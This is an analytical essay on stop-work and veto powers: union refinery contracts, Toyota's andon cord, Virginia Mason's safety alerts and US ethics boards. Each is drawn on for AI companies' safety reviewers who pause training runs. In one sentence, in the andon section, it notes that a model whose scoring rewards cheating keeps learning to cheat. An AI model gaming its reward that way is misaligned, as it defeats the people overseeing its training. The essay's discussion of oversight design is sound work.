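Union contracts deal with restarting in more detail. The United Steelworkers (USW) collected several examples in its 2022 bargaining guide. The guide is an advocacy document that the union's safety director and a former member of the Chemical Safety Board wrote to help local unions win such clauses. It quotes the contracts at length, so it is a good source for their terms, but it says there are few studies of stop-work programmes in the United States.

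A 2021 agreement at Delaware City Refining sets out how safety concerns are escalated. An employee who believes in good faith that a job is unsafe stops it, then tells the supervisor and the union steward why. The supervisor assesses the situation with the employee and can bring in higher managers and the union's safety representatives. If they can't resolve the concern, the department manager and the president of the local union assess it together and report to the refinery manager. The company's vice-president for safety and the national union's safety director are available to help.

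If the assessment finds the job unsafe, management directs the employee and everyone else not to do it until it is safe. So management gives the final order, though the union takes part in every earlier stage. The agreement does not specify what happens if the department manager and the union president disagree. Presumably the refinery manager decides. Employees lose no pay, seniority or benefits while work is stopped, even if the hazard turns out not to exist. Each case is entered in an electronic system that a joint committee reviews, so Delaware City should have a count of stops, which the offshore rule does not require.

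Chevron Phillips Chemical's agreement requires consensus before stopped work resumes. The company must discuss all the personal safety aspects with the affected workers, and they must agree to restart. Read literally, this gives each affected worker a veto over the restart. In practice, the last holdout would face the kind of group pressure that kept people quiet at Richmond. The clause the union quotes contains no deadline and no way to break a deadlock.

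The steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs has agreed to arbitration. If the company investigates and finds no unsafe condition, the union can take a written grievance directly to an arbitrator, and the employee stays off the job in the meantime. The arbitrator decides whether the employee acted in good faith and whether the condition was unsafe. If the condition was unsafe, the company must correct it before the employee returns and must pay any lost earnings.

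Of the three agreements, only the Cleveland-Cliffs one lets someone outside the company overrule management on the facts. But it does so as part of a right to refuse unsafe work, and the quoted text protects the employee without clearly stopping the job, since it does not forbid the company to give the task to someone else. Back pay also depends on the condition having been unsafe, so an employee who made an honest mistake is safe from discipline but could lose wages. The same mistake costs an employee nothing at Delaware City, so in the earlier calculation the cost of a false alarm is higher for workers at Cleveland-Cliffs.

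The USW's model process is meant to close these gaps. The worker, the union representative and the employer must all be satisfied before the task restarts or management assigns other workers who are willing to do it. If they disagree, the dispute goes immediately to arbitration. Pay continues even if the stop was unnecessary. A worker may stop a particular job, but should only recommend to a supervisor that a facility operation be shut down. California's rule goes further and lets the operator in charge shut down an operation alone.

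Arbitration would be harder to arrange for an AI training run. An arbitrator in a steel mill can inspect a crane, but one judging a dispute about a model would need technical knowledge and access to confidential systems, and thousands of machines might stand idle during the hearing. Companies would therefore have to choose arbitrators and give them access before any dispute began. They would also have to decide whether, if the arbitrator is slow, work stays stopped or resumes, as it does in Rosenbacke and colleagues' plan.

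### Blame and the final decision

The offshore rule gives workers both the authority and the responsibility to stop dangerous work. The USW tells its negotiators to avoid wording that makes stopping work a responsibility, because it lets employers blame workers after an accident, as Tosco's managers did in 1999. The union wants contracts to forbid such blame and points out that the law makes employers responsible for a safe workplace.

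The U.S. Chemical Safety Board has a similar objection. The rule promises protection from reprisals to people who stop work but not to those who fail to, so a worker may have to choose between criticism for stopping and blame for carrying on. Some may try not to notice doubtful work. Britain and Norway avoid imposing a duty to stop work. Under British regulations, elected safety representatives are not obliged to use their powers, and Norwegian representatives who halt work are not liable for the company's losses. The Board later proposed that the Secretary of the Interior ask Congress for new powers, if necessary, to protect American workers who report hazards or use stop-work authority.

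Some commenters told the bureau that stop-work programmes should stay voluntary, because fear of reprisal had kept people from using them in past accidents. The bureau replied that a compulsory programme was necessary to make everyone aware of their responsibility. A duty to stop work gives people more to lose by ignoring a known hazard, which should make them readier to act, and it lets a nervous worker tell a supervisor that the rules require it. But it is unfair to people who could not have recognised the hazard, as may have been true on the Deepwater Horizon. A duty would suit AI safety reviewers better, since looking for hazards is their job, provided that the company gives them enough access to do it.

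Employers have a reasonable case for a single final decision-maker. An emergency can't wait for a consensus, and two people with equal authority may give contradictory orders, especially where one company's rig is attached to another's platform. A badly managed shutdown can also be dangerous, which is why federal rules for plants with highly hazardous chemicals require employers to assign emergency shutdowns to qualified operators. The union's argument about legal responsibility also supports the employers' case, because whoever must answer for an accident can reasonably ask to make the decision. Even the union's model leaves the restart to qualified people under management's oversight. The remaining dispute is mainly over whether an outsider may review management's decision, and whether work stays stopped until that review.

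Naming one person also does not change that person's reasons to restart. BOEMRE examined the 2009 performance evaluations of 13 BP employees who worked on Macondo and found that 12 of the evaluations included cost savings as a specific measure. BP judged its drilling staff partly on whether they delivered a well under budget, and had no comparable measure for occupational safety. Neither section of the offshore rule prevents an operator from giving ultimate work authority to someone whose bonus depends on finishing the well.

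## The andon cord at Toyota and Ford, and its use in hospitals

At Toyota's car plants, a worker who notices a fault pulls a cord above the assembly line or presses a button, and the line stops unless someone solves the problem in time. A team leader arrives within seconds to help fix the problem and can cancel the stop. Toyota calls the system andon, after a Japanese word for a paper lantern. Workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, use it thousands of times a week, whereas the refinery workers at Richmond found it hard to stop anything that might shut down a unit.

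### From the pull to the stop

Pulling the andon cord sets off a light and a sound but doesn't immediately stop the line. In Toyota's own account, quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line*, a numbered lamp lights up on a large board, the supervisor hurries to that workstation, and the cars keep moving until they reach a "fixed position", where each worker's current task is finished.

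After a worker pulls the cord, the team leader has roughly 5 to 30 seconds before the line reaches the fixed position, according to Lean Blog's *No, One Toyota Worker Can't Stop the Whole Factory*. Mark Graban, the consultant who writes the blog, takes the timing from a handbook co-written by Jeffrey Liker, an engineering professor who studies Toyota. If the leader and the worker solve the problem in that time, the leader pulls the cord again and the line never stops. Most pulls end this way. Otherwise the line stops at the fixed position, and another pull restarts it after the repair.

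*Big Three play catch-up to Toyota plant prowess*, Tierney's article for The Detroit News from about 2004, describes a typical pull at Georgetown. Dwayne Crowder found a patch covering the holes where he had to clip a Camry's wiring. He pulled the cord, and the quick repair spared the buyer an irritating rattle.

The delay before a stop gives the leader time to help and lets everyone else finish their current task, because an interruption halfway through could cause new mistakes. Even a short stop disrupts the work as well as losing time, since the workers must get back into step with each other when the line restarts.

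In the layout that Liker's handbook describes, Toyota's line is divided into several segments, and a worker who stops the line at first stops only one of them. Small stocks of part-built cars sit between the segments, so the next segment can keep working. These buffers hold no more than about 10 minutes of work in total, so only a long stop spreads through the plant. Many people believe that one worker can halt the whole factory, and Toyota UK encourages this idea by writing that "the entire line will pause" if a problem takes too long to solve.

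Andon is therefore a stop order with a short delay, during which the worker's immediate superior, the team leader, can cancel it. It is much weaker than a binding veto, but the line still stops if the leader does nothing, much as OpenAI's training runs pause when nobody acknowledges a priority alert. The leader is also responsible for production, which would be a serious weakness if leaders and workers often disagreed about the facts. They can usually both see, however, whether a seat belt or a wiring clip fits.

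### Two thousand pulls and two

The most widely repeated figures about the cord come from a BBC report, *The triumph of lean production*, by Schifferes (2007). Schifferes reported that workers pulled the cord 2,000 times a week at Toyota's Georgetown plant but only twice a week at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan. He gave no source for either number. The BBC published the report on 27 February 2007, although Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* dates it to 2008.

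Other accounts put Georgetown's count far higher. *How Many Times Do You Pull the Andon Cord Each Day*, by Miller, cites 5,000 pulls a day, a figure from the plant's own virtual tour. Tierney reported 2,500 a shift, which is the same total if the plant ran two shifts a day. That makes 25,000 pulls over a five-day week, more than twelve times the BBC's number.

The higher count seems more likely because it appears in two places, one of them Toyota's own material, though Tierney may also have got it from Toyota. The BBC's figure could refer to something narrower, such as a single line or only the pulls that led to a stop. It could also be a mistake, since 2,000 is the number of vehicles the plant built each day, according to the virtual tour. Either figure is far higher than Ford's. At 5,000 pulls a day, Georgetown's workers called for help two or three times for every car. It's hard to believe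 that a new truck plant had only two problems a week.

Schifferes attributed Ford's low number of pulls to "generations of mistrust between shop-floor workers and managers." Liker told Graban that this was accurate but incomplete. According to Lean Blog's *2,000 vs. 2*, Ford had spent a couple of years preparing the plant with former Toyota staff, and had created team leaders who did not work on the line so they could answer pulls. Ford's finance department then compared Dearborn with Kentucky Truck, a sister plant that built the same trucks without such leaders, and warned that it would abolish the role unless the role proved its value.

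Liker thinks Dearborn's approach would have worked with time and the right conditions, but he admits he cannot prove it. He also blames the old seniority system, which governed how workers moved between jobs. *Thirty Years Later* states that the team-leader role disappeared, while Graban's fuller account describes only the threat that it would.

The two explanations are compatible. Workers who don't trust their managers will expect trouble if they pull the cord, and they have little reason to change their minds if the company doubts that the people who respond are worth the money. But the explanations rest on the judgement of one journalist and one academic, and neither account quotes a worker from Dearborn.

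Pull counts are also a poor measure of quality. General Motors' Oshawa plant won a leading North American quality award for 2003, and a supervisor there told Tierney that it used to get 17 andon pulls a day and was now aiming for six. As with stops at a refinery, a low count can be a good or a bad sign, and setting a target makes it more likely that workers are keeping quiet about problems. Miller recalls Taiichi Ohno, one of the creators of Toyota's production system, saying that a line that never stops is either extremely good or extremely bad. A published count of how often an AI company's safety reviewers stopped work would be just as hard to interpret.

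### The people who answer

Ford's finance department was questioning a real expense. *Use of a Queueing Model to Design a Lean System*, Flinchbaugh's teaching case from MIT, describes the staffing of a plant that uses andon. One team leader supports 6 to 10 workers, and a group leader runs each segment of 20 to 40 workstations. A car assembly plant typically has 250 to 500 stations. With one worker at each, it would need at least 25 team leaders per shift and possibly more than 80.

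The plant also needs slack. In Flinchbaugh's example, each buffer holds 15 vehicles, and the segment before it runs 3% faster than the one after it to make up for stops. The plant works two shifts instead of three, which leaves time for overtime and for refilling the buffers. Even so, he expects the last segment to run out of cars 8% of the time. Bigger buffers would reduce that loss, but they cost money, take up floor space, and make problems harder to solve because faulty cars sit in them unnoticed.

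All this assumes a fairly reliable process. In the Toyota data Flinchbaugh uses, a pull leads to a stop once in 550 completed jobs on average, and he asks his students whether another carmaker can fairly assume the same rate. If pulls come too often, the leaders cannot keep up. Liker's handbook therefore advises companies not to let workers stop the line until the process is stable and the leaders are in place.

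Companies are tempted to give these leaders other work. *Thirty Years Later* quotes an anonymous 2019 review by an employee of Hino Motors, a truck maker that Toyota then controlled. The employee wrote that team leaders at the West Virginia plant were usually covering for missing workers, so they were "not really available to lead their team." One review is weak evidence about a plant, but it describes an obvious way for the system to fail. Graban has also seen a hospital send its stop-the-line calls to an e-mail inbox, or to a phone line that sometimes went to voicemail.

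An AI company would have the same expense. If a reviewer pauses a training run at night, someone who understands the run has to be awake and free to investigate. Otherwise the machines sit idle until morning, and the reviewer may hesitate to pause a run the next time.

### When stopping raises output

Stopping a line to fix a fault can raise or lower the number of good products, depending on the kind of fault. Kim and Gershwin distinguish two extremes in *Quality and Quantity Modeling of a Production Line*. After a tool breaks, every part may be bad until somebody repairs the machine. Other faults are random, so one bad part gives no reason to expect another.

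Take the broken tool first. Suppose a machine runs well for an average time T, makes bad parts for a time d before anyone notices, and then stands idle for a time s during the repair. In the simplest version of Kim and Gershwin's model, the share of the machine's capacity that ends up as good parts is

T / (T + d + s).

Total output, as a share of capacity, is (T + d) / (T + d + s). Suppose T is 10 hours and s is half an hour. If workers take 5 hours to notice the fault, total output is 97% of capacity, but good output is only 65%. If they notice and stop the machine within 6 minutes, total output falls to 95%, while good output rises to 94%. A manager who looked only at total output would conclude that stopping quickly had done harm.

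With random faults the result is the opposite, because stopping the machine loses production without preventing any bad parts. If one part in 100 is bad and the machine keeps running, it produces good parts at 99% of its capacity. If workers stop it after each bad part for as long as it takes to make ten more, they get 99 good parts in the time needed to make 110, or 90% of capacity. Real faults are a mixture of both kinds, and Kim and Gershwin argue that Toyota's policy implicitly assumes the persistent kind.

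At General Motors' research centre, Li and Blumenfeld (2005) modelled andon-type production lines in *Analysis of Andon Type Transfer Production Lines*. They found that when repairs are short, stopping the line to solve problems is the better way to produce a high output of good products.

These are mathematical models, not measurements from working plants, but the distinction applies to AI training. If a training run's scoring system rewards cheating, the model keeps learning to cheat until someone intervenes, so stopping early prevents further damage. A single strange answer may be chance or the first sign of a persistent fault, and a reviewer may have to decide whether to stop the run without knowing which it is.

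### Patient safety alerts at Virginia Mason

Virginia Mason Medical Center, a hospital in Seattle, copied the andon system in 2002 after its executives watched Toyota workers in Japan. Virginia Mason Institute's *Safety Crusade* describes how Cathie Furman, the executive in charge of quality, saw a worker stop the line and colleagues come to help. She thought someone would scream at a nurse who did that in a hospital. Some staff feared that work would never restart because hospitals make so many mistakes.

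The hospital called its version the patient safety alert. Any employee can raise one by phone or online. *Alert system helps stop error before it harms* (2009) reports that staff who see a danger to a patient must raise an alert and "stop the line" immediately. A senior executive, rather than a supervisor, responds because the chief executive, Gary Kaplan, wanted staff to see that the hospital was serious. In the early years, an executive could dismiss an alert as unjustified only if Furman agreed, and she took doubtful cases to Kaplan.

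At first the hospital accepted alerts only for significant events, and staff and executives spent a lot of time arguing about which ones qualified. In February 2005 it began to accept any safety concern and to sort alerts by severity. About 1% are red, for anything life-threatening or seriously harmful, and 8% are orange. The rest are yellow and can be for something as minor as an out-of-date tuna sandwich. Most alerts are therefore reports of a hazard, so the total does not show how often someone stopped a patient's treatment.

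The total number of alerts has grown quickly. *Safety Crusade*, which describes the hospital up to about 2010, counts more than 15,000 since 2002, or roughly 2,000 a year. Virginia Mason Institute's *Patient Safety Survey Participation Sharply Increases* reports the 50,000th alert in September 2014 and an average of 879, apparently per month, by the end of that year. That would be more than 10,000 a year, or about two for each of the hospital's 5,000 employees.

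Since 2007, the executive responsible for a red alert has had to present it to a committee of the hospital's board, and only the board can close it. Board members sometimes reject the proposed remedy and ask for more work. This is stricter than the offshore drilling rule, which lets one person on the rig decide whether the danger has passed. But closing an alert is separate from restarting treatment, which often can't wait for a board.

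Staff were slow to use the system. Nurses feared the anger of doctors, and doctors did not want to report each other. Some employees had reported problems before and seen nothing happen. The hospital credits one nurse with changing their minds. She noticed that a cancer patient had not had two tests required before chemotherapy, and the doctor told her to start anyway. She went to the head of cancer services, who told the doctor that the nurse was right. When the doctor then abused her over the phone, the head raised an alert, and the hospital took the doctor off duty while it investigated. Senior executives thanked the nurse in person.

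In the institute's later account, however, the nurse raised both alerts herself, and the executive who answered the first one ordered the doctor to stop. In the earlier account, she relied on a sympathetic senior doctor, and the formal system was used only after the dispute over treatment had ended. In both accounts, someone with power over the doctor quickly took her side.

The system also failed badly. In November 2004 a technician preparing for a procedure on Mary McClinton filled a syringe with antiseptic instead of the dye that makes blood vessels visible. Both liquids were clear and sat in identical bowls. A doctor injected the antiseptic, and she died 19 days later. Staff had been able to raise alerts for two years, and some people who had seen the bowls had wondered whether the arrangement was safe. *Hospitals Taking Safety Cues From Manufacturers* (Smerd, 2007) quotes the hospital's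 admission in a memo that many had known of the hazard and of a simple way to prevent it.

Afterwards the hospital put the antiseptic on swab sticks, so that nobody could draw it into a syringe. Like the better steel at Richmond, this change protects people without relying on anyone to speak up. The hospital also made safety its only goal for 2005 and linked executives' pay to measurable safety improvements, whereas BP had judged its drilling staff partly on cost savings.

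There is some evidence that the alerts made patients safer, but it is weak. Liability claims fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015. Insurance costs fell by 26% from 2007 to 2008 and by another 12% the following year, while other hospitals in the area were paying more. But the hospital was changing many other procedures at the same time. It had also begun to admit errors to patients, apologise and pay for the harm, and Furman believes patients often sue because they want an apology. The figures come from the institute that promotes the hospital's methods, and they include no comparison of wards or hospitals with and without alerts.

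In 2013, 80% of staff who answered Virginia Mason's safety survey agreed that people speak up freely about risks to patients. By then, executives had spent eleven years answering alerts and publicly thanking those who raised them. Becker’s Hospital Review's *Why Virginia Mason Medical Center took a page out of Toyota’s book* reports that the hospital is one of 12 in the country with 26 consecutive "A" safety grades from the Leapfrog Group. Those grades cover the whole hospital, so they can't show how much the alerts contributed.

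### Car faults and research risks

Toyota's workers get a lot of practice at deciding when to pull the cord. Faults are frequent and usually visible, and a worker who pulls the cord learns within a minute or so whether there was a problem. Pulling it by mistake also wastes little time. Tierney reports that stoppages at Georgetown came to 6 to 8 minutes a shift, or less than a fifth of a second for each of the 2,500 pulls. With so little time lost, the earlier calculation implies that a worker should pull the cord at the slightest doubt. Workers who have pulled it many times and received help without blame also have good reason to think that the next pull will be safe.

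A safety reviewer in an AI company might stop a training run only a few times a year. The reason may be a rare behaviour that nobody can reproduce on demand, and nobody will see an accident that the stop prevented. Colleagues may never find out whether the reviewer was right, but they will know how much the idle machines cost. The reviewer therefore can't earn their trust as a Toyota worker does, through thousands of small cases that everyone can check.

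Some stops in AI research are more like a pull of the andon cord than others. A reviewer could pause an evaluation for ten minutes while an engineer checks whether its sandbox is connected to the internet. But if they disagree about whether a model is too dangerous to keep training, no team leader can settle the question in 30 seconds.

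## How ethics boards use their power to refuse research

American ethics boards, called institutional review boards (IRBs), must approve most federally funded research on human subjects before it begins. If a board refuses a study, nobody at the university or hospital where the researchers work can let it go ahead. This makes IRBs the clearest legal example of a binding veto over research. They have had this power for about fifty years. They rarely refuse a study outright, but they often demand changes.

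Congress required the boards because of the Tuskegee syphilis study. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began tracking hundreds of African American men, some with syphilis and some without, to record the course of the disease. Penicillin was the standard treatment by 1943, but the researchers did not offer it to the infected men until the Associated Press exposed their mistreatment in 1972. Under the National Research Act of 1974, any organisation that applied to the federal health department for money to study human subjects had to set up a board. The United States now has about 2,300 boards, most of them at universities, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office.

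### What a board can do

The boards' powers come from the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal departments share. *Amended Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018), from the Department of Health and Human Services, requires each board to have at least five members with varied backgrounds. At least one must work mainly in science, at least one mainly outside it, and at least one must have no other tie to the institution. Members with a conflicting interest in a project may answer questions about it but not take part in the review. A study can be approved only if a majority of the members attend, including a non-scientist, and a majority of those present vote for it. On a board of five, two votes are therefore enough to approve a study if only three members attend.

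The board can approve a study, require changes before approving it, or refuse. If it refuses, it must give its reasons in writing and let the researcher respond. The institution's officials may turn down research that the board has approved, but they may not approve research that the board hasn't. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies the same rule to the drug and device research it regulates (eCFR, *§ 56.112 Review by institution*).

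The board can also halt research that has already begun, by suspending or ending its approval. It may do this if the researchers break the board's conditions or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm, and it must report the decision to the institution and the federal department. Because the research needs approval to continue, the board in effect also decides whether it can restart.

For research with minimal risk, one experienced member of an ethics board can approve a study or require changes, but only a full meeting can refuse it. This protects researchers from a single hostile reviewer. It also spares reviewers from taking the blame for a refusal alone, which one employee at the Richmond refinery feared.

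Two limits on the boards' power would matter in AI research. Boards review only research on human subjects, so they would not review a training run that involves none. Under the Common Rule, they also should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained among the risks of a study. A board can refuse an experiment because it would endanger the volunteers, but not because others might use the results to harm a great many people. An AI company that copied this rule would stop its safety reviewers from considering many of the harms they are there to prevent.

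The veto also depends on researchers bringing their work to the board. HHS lists five letters sent to four institutions between 2013 and 2020 about research that went ahead without a board's review or approval.

### How often boards refuse

In 1969 Barber and colleagues surveyed 300 boards that reviewed biomedical research, interviewing one person at each institution. According to the summary in the National Academies' *Selected Studies of IRB Operations*, 34% of the boards had never changed or rejected a project. Gray, Cooke and Tannenbaum later studied projects that boards at 61 American institutions had reviewed in 1974 and 1975. The boards had changed or asked for more information about 50% of these projects, and had approved 44% as they stood. Boards seemed much more active in the second survey, but the two are hard to compare because the first counted boards that had never intervened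 and the second counted projects.

A study for the National Institutes of Health in the 1990s covered 491 American ethics boards. It found that the boards rejected few proposals outright but approved fewer than 20% as submitted, according to *Institutional Review Boards and Social Science Research*, a report by the American Association of University Professors.

An ethics board may refuse few proposals or none. Chlebowski (1984) followed one at an American teaching hospital for a year. The board refused none of 168 new proposals and deferred 13. Researchers resubmitted nine of the deferred proposals and won approval, but they dropped the other four, so a deferral sometimes had the same effect as a refusal.

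In *Is Your Ethics Committee Efficient?* (2014), Adams, Kaewkungwal and colleagues counted the decisions of their own faculty's ethics committee in Thailand on 278 new studies between January 2010 and September 2013. The committee refused 2% of clinical studies and 1% of the others, or about three studies in all. It approved 85% of the clinical studies and 98% of the rest, usually after asking for changes. It also closed eight studies because the researchers had not replied for more than six months. Even this refusal rate was fairly high. Of 183 organisations that supplied figures to an American accreditation body in 2012, only about a tenth refused 2% or more of proposals.

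A much higher figure from Taiwan is misleading. *Latent variable modeling and its implications for institutional review board review* (Tzeng, Wu and Hsu, 2015) examined 221 proposals to a military hospital's board between 2008 and 2012, and classed 56 as not approved. But those 56 include proposals the board wanted to see again after revision, so the number of real refusals may have been far smaller.

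### Why refusals are rare

Rare refusals could mean that researchers fix problems in advance to avoid a veto, as defenders of veto power in AI research would hope, or that the board approves nearly everything.

A board that approves fewer than one proposal in five as submitted is not just a rubber stamp, but it would not need to ask for so many changes if researchers were good at anticipating its objections. The Thai committee asked about 90% of clinical researchers to revise how they would obtain consent. Boards seem mostly to negotiate with researchers, and their power to refuse gives researchers a reason to accept changes they might otherwise ignore.

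The changes ethics boards make may not do much good. Boards in the 1970s most often altered consent forms and procedures, but Gray and colleagues found no significant difference in readability or completeness between the original forms and the revised ones.

Boards also seem to miss some serious problems. In the 1990s, a federal advisory committee on radiation experiments examined the documents for 125 studies that government departments had approved and funded between 1990 and 1993. Its reviewers had few or no ethical concerns about 68% of the studies, but put 14% in the two worst grades of a five-point scale, all of which carried more than minimal risk. Some consent forms, for example, suggested that patients might benefit from an experimental drug when this was very unlikely. Nobody knows how many such studies there would have been without the boards.

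Capture could explain some of the leniency, since a board may consist almost entirely of the researchers' colleagues. The Taiwanese data are weak evidence against this. The board initially did not approve 31% of proposals from the hospital's own researchers, compared with 12% of those from outside, which is the opposite of what simple favouritism would produce. Tzeng and colleagues suggest that the insiders may have been less experienced, so the difference does not prove that the board was impartial.

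Deterrence is the hardest effect to measure because it happens before the board sees a proposal. Researchers would have to compare early drafts with submitted proposals, or similar research with and without a board. *A Scoping Review of Empirical Research Relating to Quality and Effectiveness* (Nicholls, Hayes and colleagues, 2015) found 198 studies of ethics review but no controlled trials. Deterrence is therefore only plausible, but there is good evidence that boards often make small corrections.

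An AI company could assess its reviewers by keeping the original and approved versions of every proposal and asking an outsider whether the changes made the work safer.

### When boards disagree

Goldman and Katz (1982) sent three proposals to boards at major American universities with medical colleges, and 22 boards agreed to review them. Each proposal had serious ethical problems, a flawed design and an incomplete consent form. The boards reached different decisions, and many approved the flawed designs. Most objected to the consent forms, but they did not consistently find the same faults.

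The chair of one of the boards replied that judging scientific design was not their job. The current Common Rule makes it partly their job, because a board must find that the procedures are consistent with sound research design. The dispute shows that reviewers with the same legal power can have very different ideas of what that power is for.

Adams and colleagues cite a comparison of boards in Europe and the United States in which only 5 of 26 reports won approval from every board. They also describe Abbott and Grady's 2011 review of 43 studies of American boards, which documented inconsistencies in the boards' structure, procedures and decisions. According to Nicholls and colleagues, Abbott and Grady concluded that people need clearer expectations of ethics review, and that data on the risks participants actually face would help.

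Some disagreement between boards is reasonable, because under the regulation they have to weigh risks against benefits and consider community attitudes. But researchers who see one board forbid what another allows are likely to conclude that the decision depends on who happens to be on the board. Since 2020, most federally funded studies that span several American institutions have had to use a single board. This prevents contradictory decisions but removes the chance that a second board will catch what the first one missed.

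Paired review teams in an AI company would probably disagree too, since each would know a different project and develop its own habits. If one team stopped a training run that another would have allowed, the research manager would have a good argument for weakening the veto. To find such differences before they affected a real decision, the company could give all its teams the same test cases, as Goldman and Katz did.

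### Delay and cost

Researchers complain more about delay than refusal. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* (Caligiuri, Allen and colleagues, 2017) covers 807 clinical trials that boards at five University of California campuses approved in 2014. The median approval time was 60 days for federally funded trials and 84 days for privately funded ones.

The boards caused only part of the delay. Many trials also needed separate reviews, such as checks of biological safety or of which treatments the hospital could bill to insurers. At three campuses, 15% of trials needed at least three such reviews, and the median approval time was 58 days. At the other two campuses, half the trials needed that many, and the median was 85 days. Caligiuri and colleagues also cite an earlier study of 218 cancer trials, in which board approval took less than a quarter of the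 time needed to start a trial. In Thailand, the committee usually replied within about a month, and slow responses from researchers were one of the main reasons approval took longer than planned.

A required review also tends to take on other tasks, because every project has to go through it. Berry, Khodyakov and colleagues (2019), in *Profile of Institutional Review Board Characteristics Prior to the 2019 Implementation*, found that many American boards had duties beyond protecting subjects, and that institutions found it convenient to run other reviews through them. An AI company could easily start using its safety review to check copyright, privacy and publicity as well, and researchers would then blame the safety team for the whole delay.

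Some of the delay depends on which committee reviews the trial. Caligiuri and colleagues compared late-stage trials that ran at several sites and found that three of the 15 committees took a median of 57 days to review a trial, while the others took 28.5. Those three handled 30% of the trials but produced 82% of the unusually slow reviews.

Boards can apparently reduce delays. The California boards received monthly reports on their data during the study, and their median approval time fell from 103 days in the first quarter to 62 in the third. Part of this drop may come from how the study selected trials. It included only those submitted and approved within the same calendar year, so a trial submitted in September counted only if a board approved it by December. Caligiuri and colleagues also warn that they did not measure the quality of the reviews, and faster reviews may be less careful.

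There is much less evidence about cost. The cost studies that Nicholls and colleagues cite as examples counted things like travel, office space and sheets of paper, but the greatest loss may be research that starts late or never starts.

Review, like stopping work, is justified only if the harm it averts outweighs the burden it imposes, here delay and paperwork. If boards did good only by refusing studies, and they refused 1% of them, each refusal would have to avert a harm more than 100 times as large as the average burden of a review. If the changes they required averted equally serious harm in another 9% of studies, that harm would only have to be more than 10 times as large as the burden. The case for the boards therefore depends heavily on whether those changes help.

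### Critics and defenders

Social scientists have long argued that boards apply rules designed for medicine to research that poses little risk. According to the American Association of University Professors (AAUP), boards have told historians to submit detailed questionnaires before conducting any interviews, and to destroy the tapes afterwards or keep them private, even though preserving such interviews is much of the purpose of oral history. The boards' power grew without any change in the law, because about three-quarters of the largest American research institutions had chosen to send all their research on human subjects to a board, including work that the federal rules did not cover.

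Some scholars argue that having to ask permission violates academic freedom. The American Association of University Professors, which exists partly to defend that freedom, disagrees. It argues that nobody has a right to federal money without conditions, and that researchers with other funding still have a duty not to harm their subjects. But it accepts that a board would threaten academic freedom if it banned research on a subject such as abortion because people found it offensive. A veto over AI research would carry a similar risk if reviewers could block work they merely disliked, which is one reason to require written grounds for each refusal.

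In the 1970s survey, 69% of biomedical researchers and 55% of behavioural and social scientists agreed that board review had improved the quality of research at their institution at least to some extent. However, 43% of the first group and 49% of the second thought that the board made judgements it was not qualified to make. Boards that asked for more changes or information tended to be less popular, so a board that wants its colleagues' goodwill has a reason to ask for less.

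Other critics think boards are too lenient. Arnold Ventures' *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight* calls on Congress to have the health department develop specific measures for boards to use in judging the quality of trials. Similar calls for stronger protection followed a patient's death in a gene-transfer study at the University of Pennsylvania in 1999.

The argument over whether ethics boards do more good than harm is hard to settle because nobody can identify the most important cases on either side: the volunteers who are alive because a board changed a study, and the patients who died because review delayed a treatment by a year.

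### The missing measure of effectiveness

GAO had once obtained a commercial board's approval for a fictitious medical device. In 2023 it reported that neither the FDA nor the Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the health department's office for overseeing boards, had assessed how well the boards protect people. Federal bodies had been recommending since 1998 that the two agencies find a way to do so.

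Researchers, sponsors and hospitals also protect subjects, so it is hard to isolate what an ethics board contributes. There is also no validated measure of a board's success. Nicholls and colleagues found 16 studies that discussed the quality or effectiveness of boards' decisions, but none defined either term precisely enough to measure it. Only seven of the 198 studies they reviewed focused on research participants. Board chairs, administrators and members told Berry and colleagues that they were very satisfied with how well their boards protected subjects, but they were judging their own work.

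Inspectors check whether boards follow the rules. In its formal letters to boards, the FDA most often cited inadequate minutes and missing written procedures, but a board that keeps good records can still make bad decisions. OHRP carried out an average of only seven inspections a year between 2010 and 2021, covering less than 1% of the boards it oversees. It found violations in about half of its routine inspections but did not impose restrictions on any of the boards.

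GAO recommended that the department bring together people who know the system and look for ways to measure how effective the boards are. One option was to give boards mock proposals with known ethical problems and see whether they noticed the problems. An AI company could test its safety reviewers the same way, for example by hiding a flaw in an evaluation plan.

The department asked its advisory committee on human research protections (SACHRP) to define a high-quality board. SACHRP (2023) suggested that such a board has well-trained members who deliberate carefully and protect participants without imposing excessive burdens on researchers. This definition mostly describes how a good board works and does not provide a way to count the harm it prevents. The committee acknowledged that inspections, accreditation and training are only proxies for effectiveness, and asked for research grants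 to find better measures.

The department and the FDA also formed a working group and consulted other agencies. In its latest update, from June 2024, GAO called these steps promising but still listed the recommendation as partially addressed.

Since then the government has dismantled much of the system that was supposed to do this work. It abolished the advisory committee on 31 March 2025, according to HHS's *SACHRP Committee*. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, reports that OHRP shrank to about 10 staff that spring, compared with about 40 at full strength. In July the government dismissed the office's director, Molly Klote, who had held the post for six months. *Klote's Termination Disrupts Major Efforts Launched to 'Fix' OHRP, the Common Rule* (Defino, 2025) reports that she had just arranged for the Department of Veterans Affairs to pay for a new staff member to study parts of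 the Common Rule.

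## How researchers choose or avoid their ethics board

If an ethics board rejects a study, the researcher can often submit it to another. Many sponsors also choose which board reviews their study, and some experiments on people need no board review. In 2008, GAO investigators began testing how easily a dangerous study could get approved.

### An invented device and three boards

The investigators made up a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence, and a product to help women heal after surgery. The product matched several of the FDA's examples of devices that pose a significant risk. The investigators sent a plan for a human trial to three independent boards, meaning ones that do not belong to an organisation that conducts or sponsors research.

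Two of the boards objected strongly to the plan, according to *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009). One asked for the results of the animal tests the plan mentioned, and its manager later said she had worried about infection. An employee there called the plan "awful" and "junk". The other board voted unanimously to reject the plan, and one member called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board."

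The third board approved the trial after asking for little more than simpler language in the consent form. The investigators had falsely told the board that the FDA had already cleared the product. Nobody checked the FDA's public database, and the minutes describe the product as "probably very safe".

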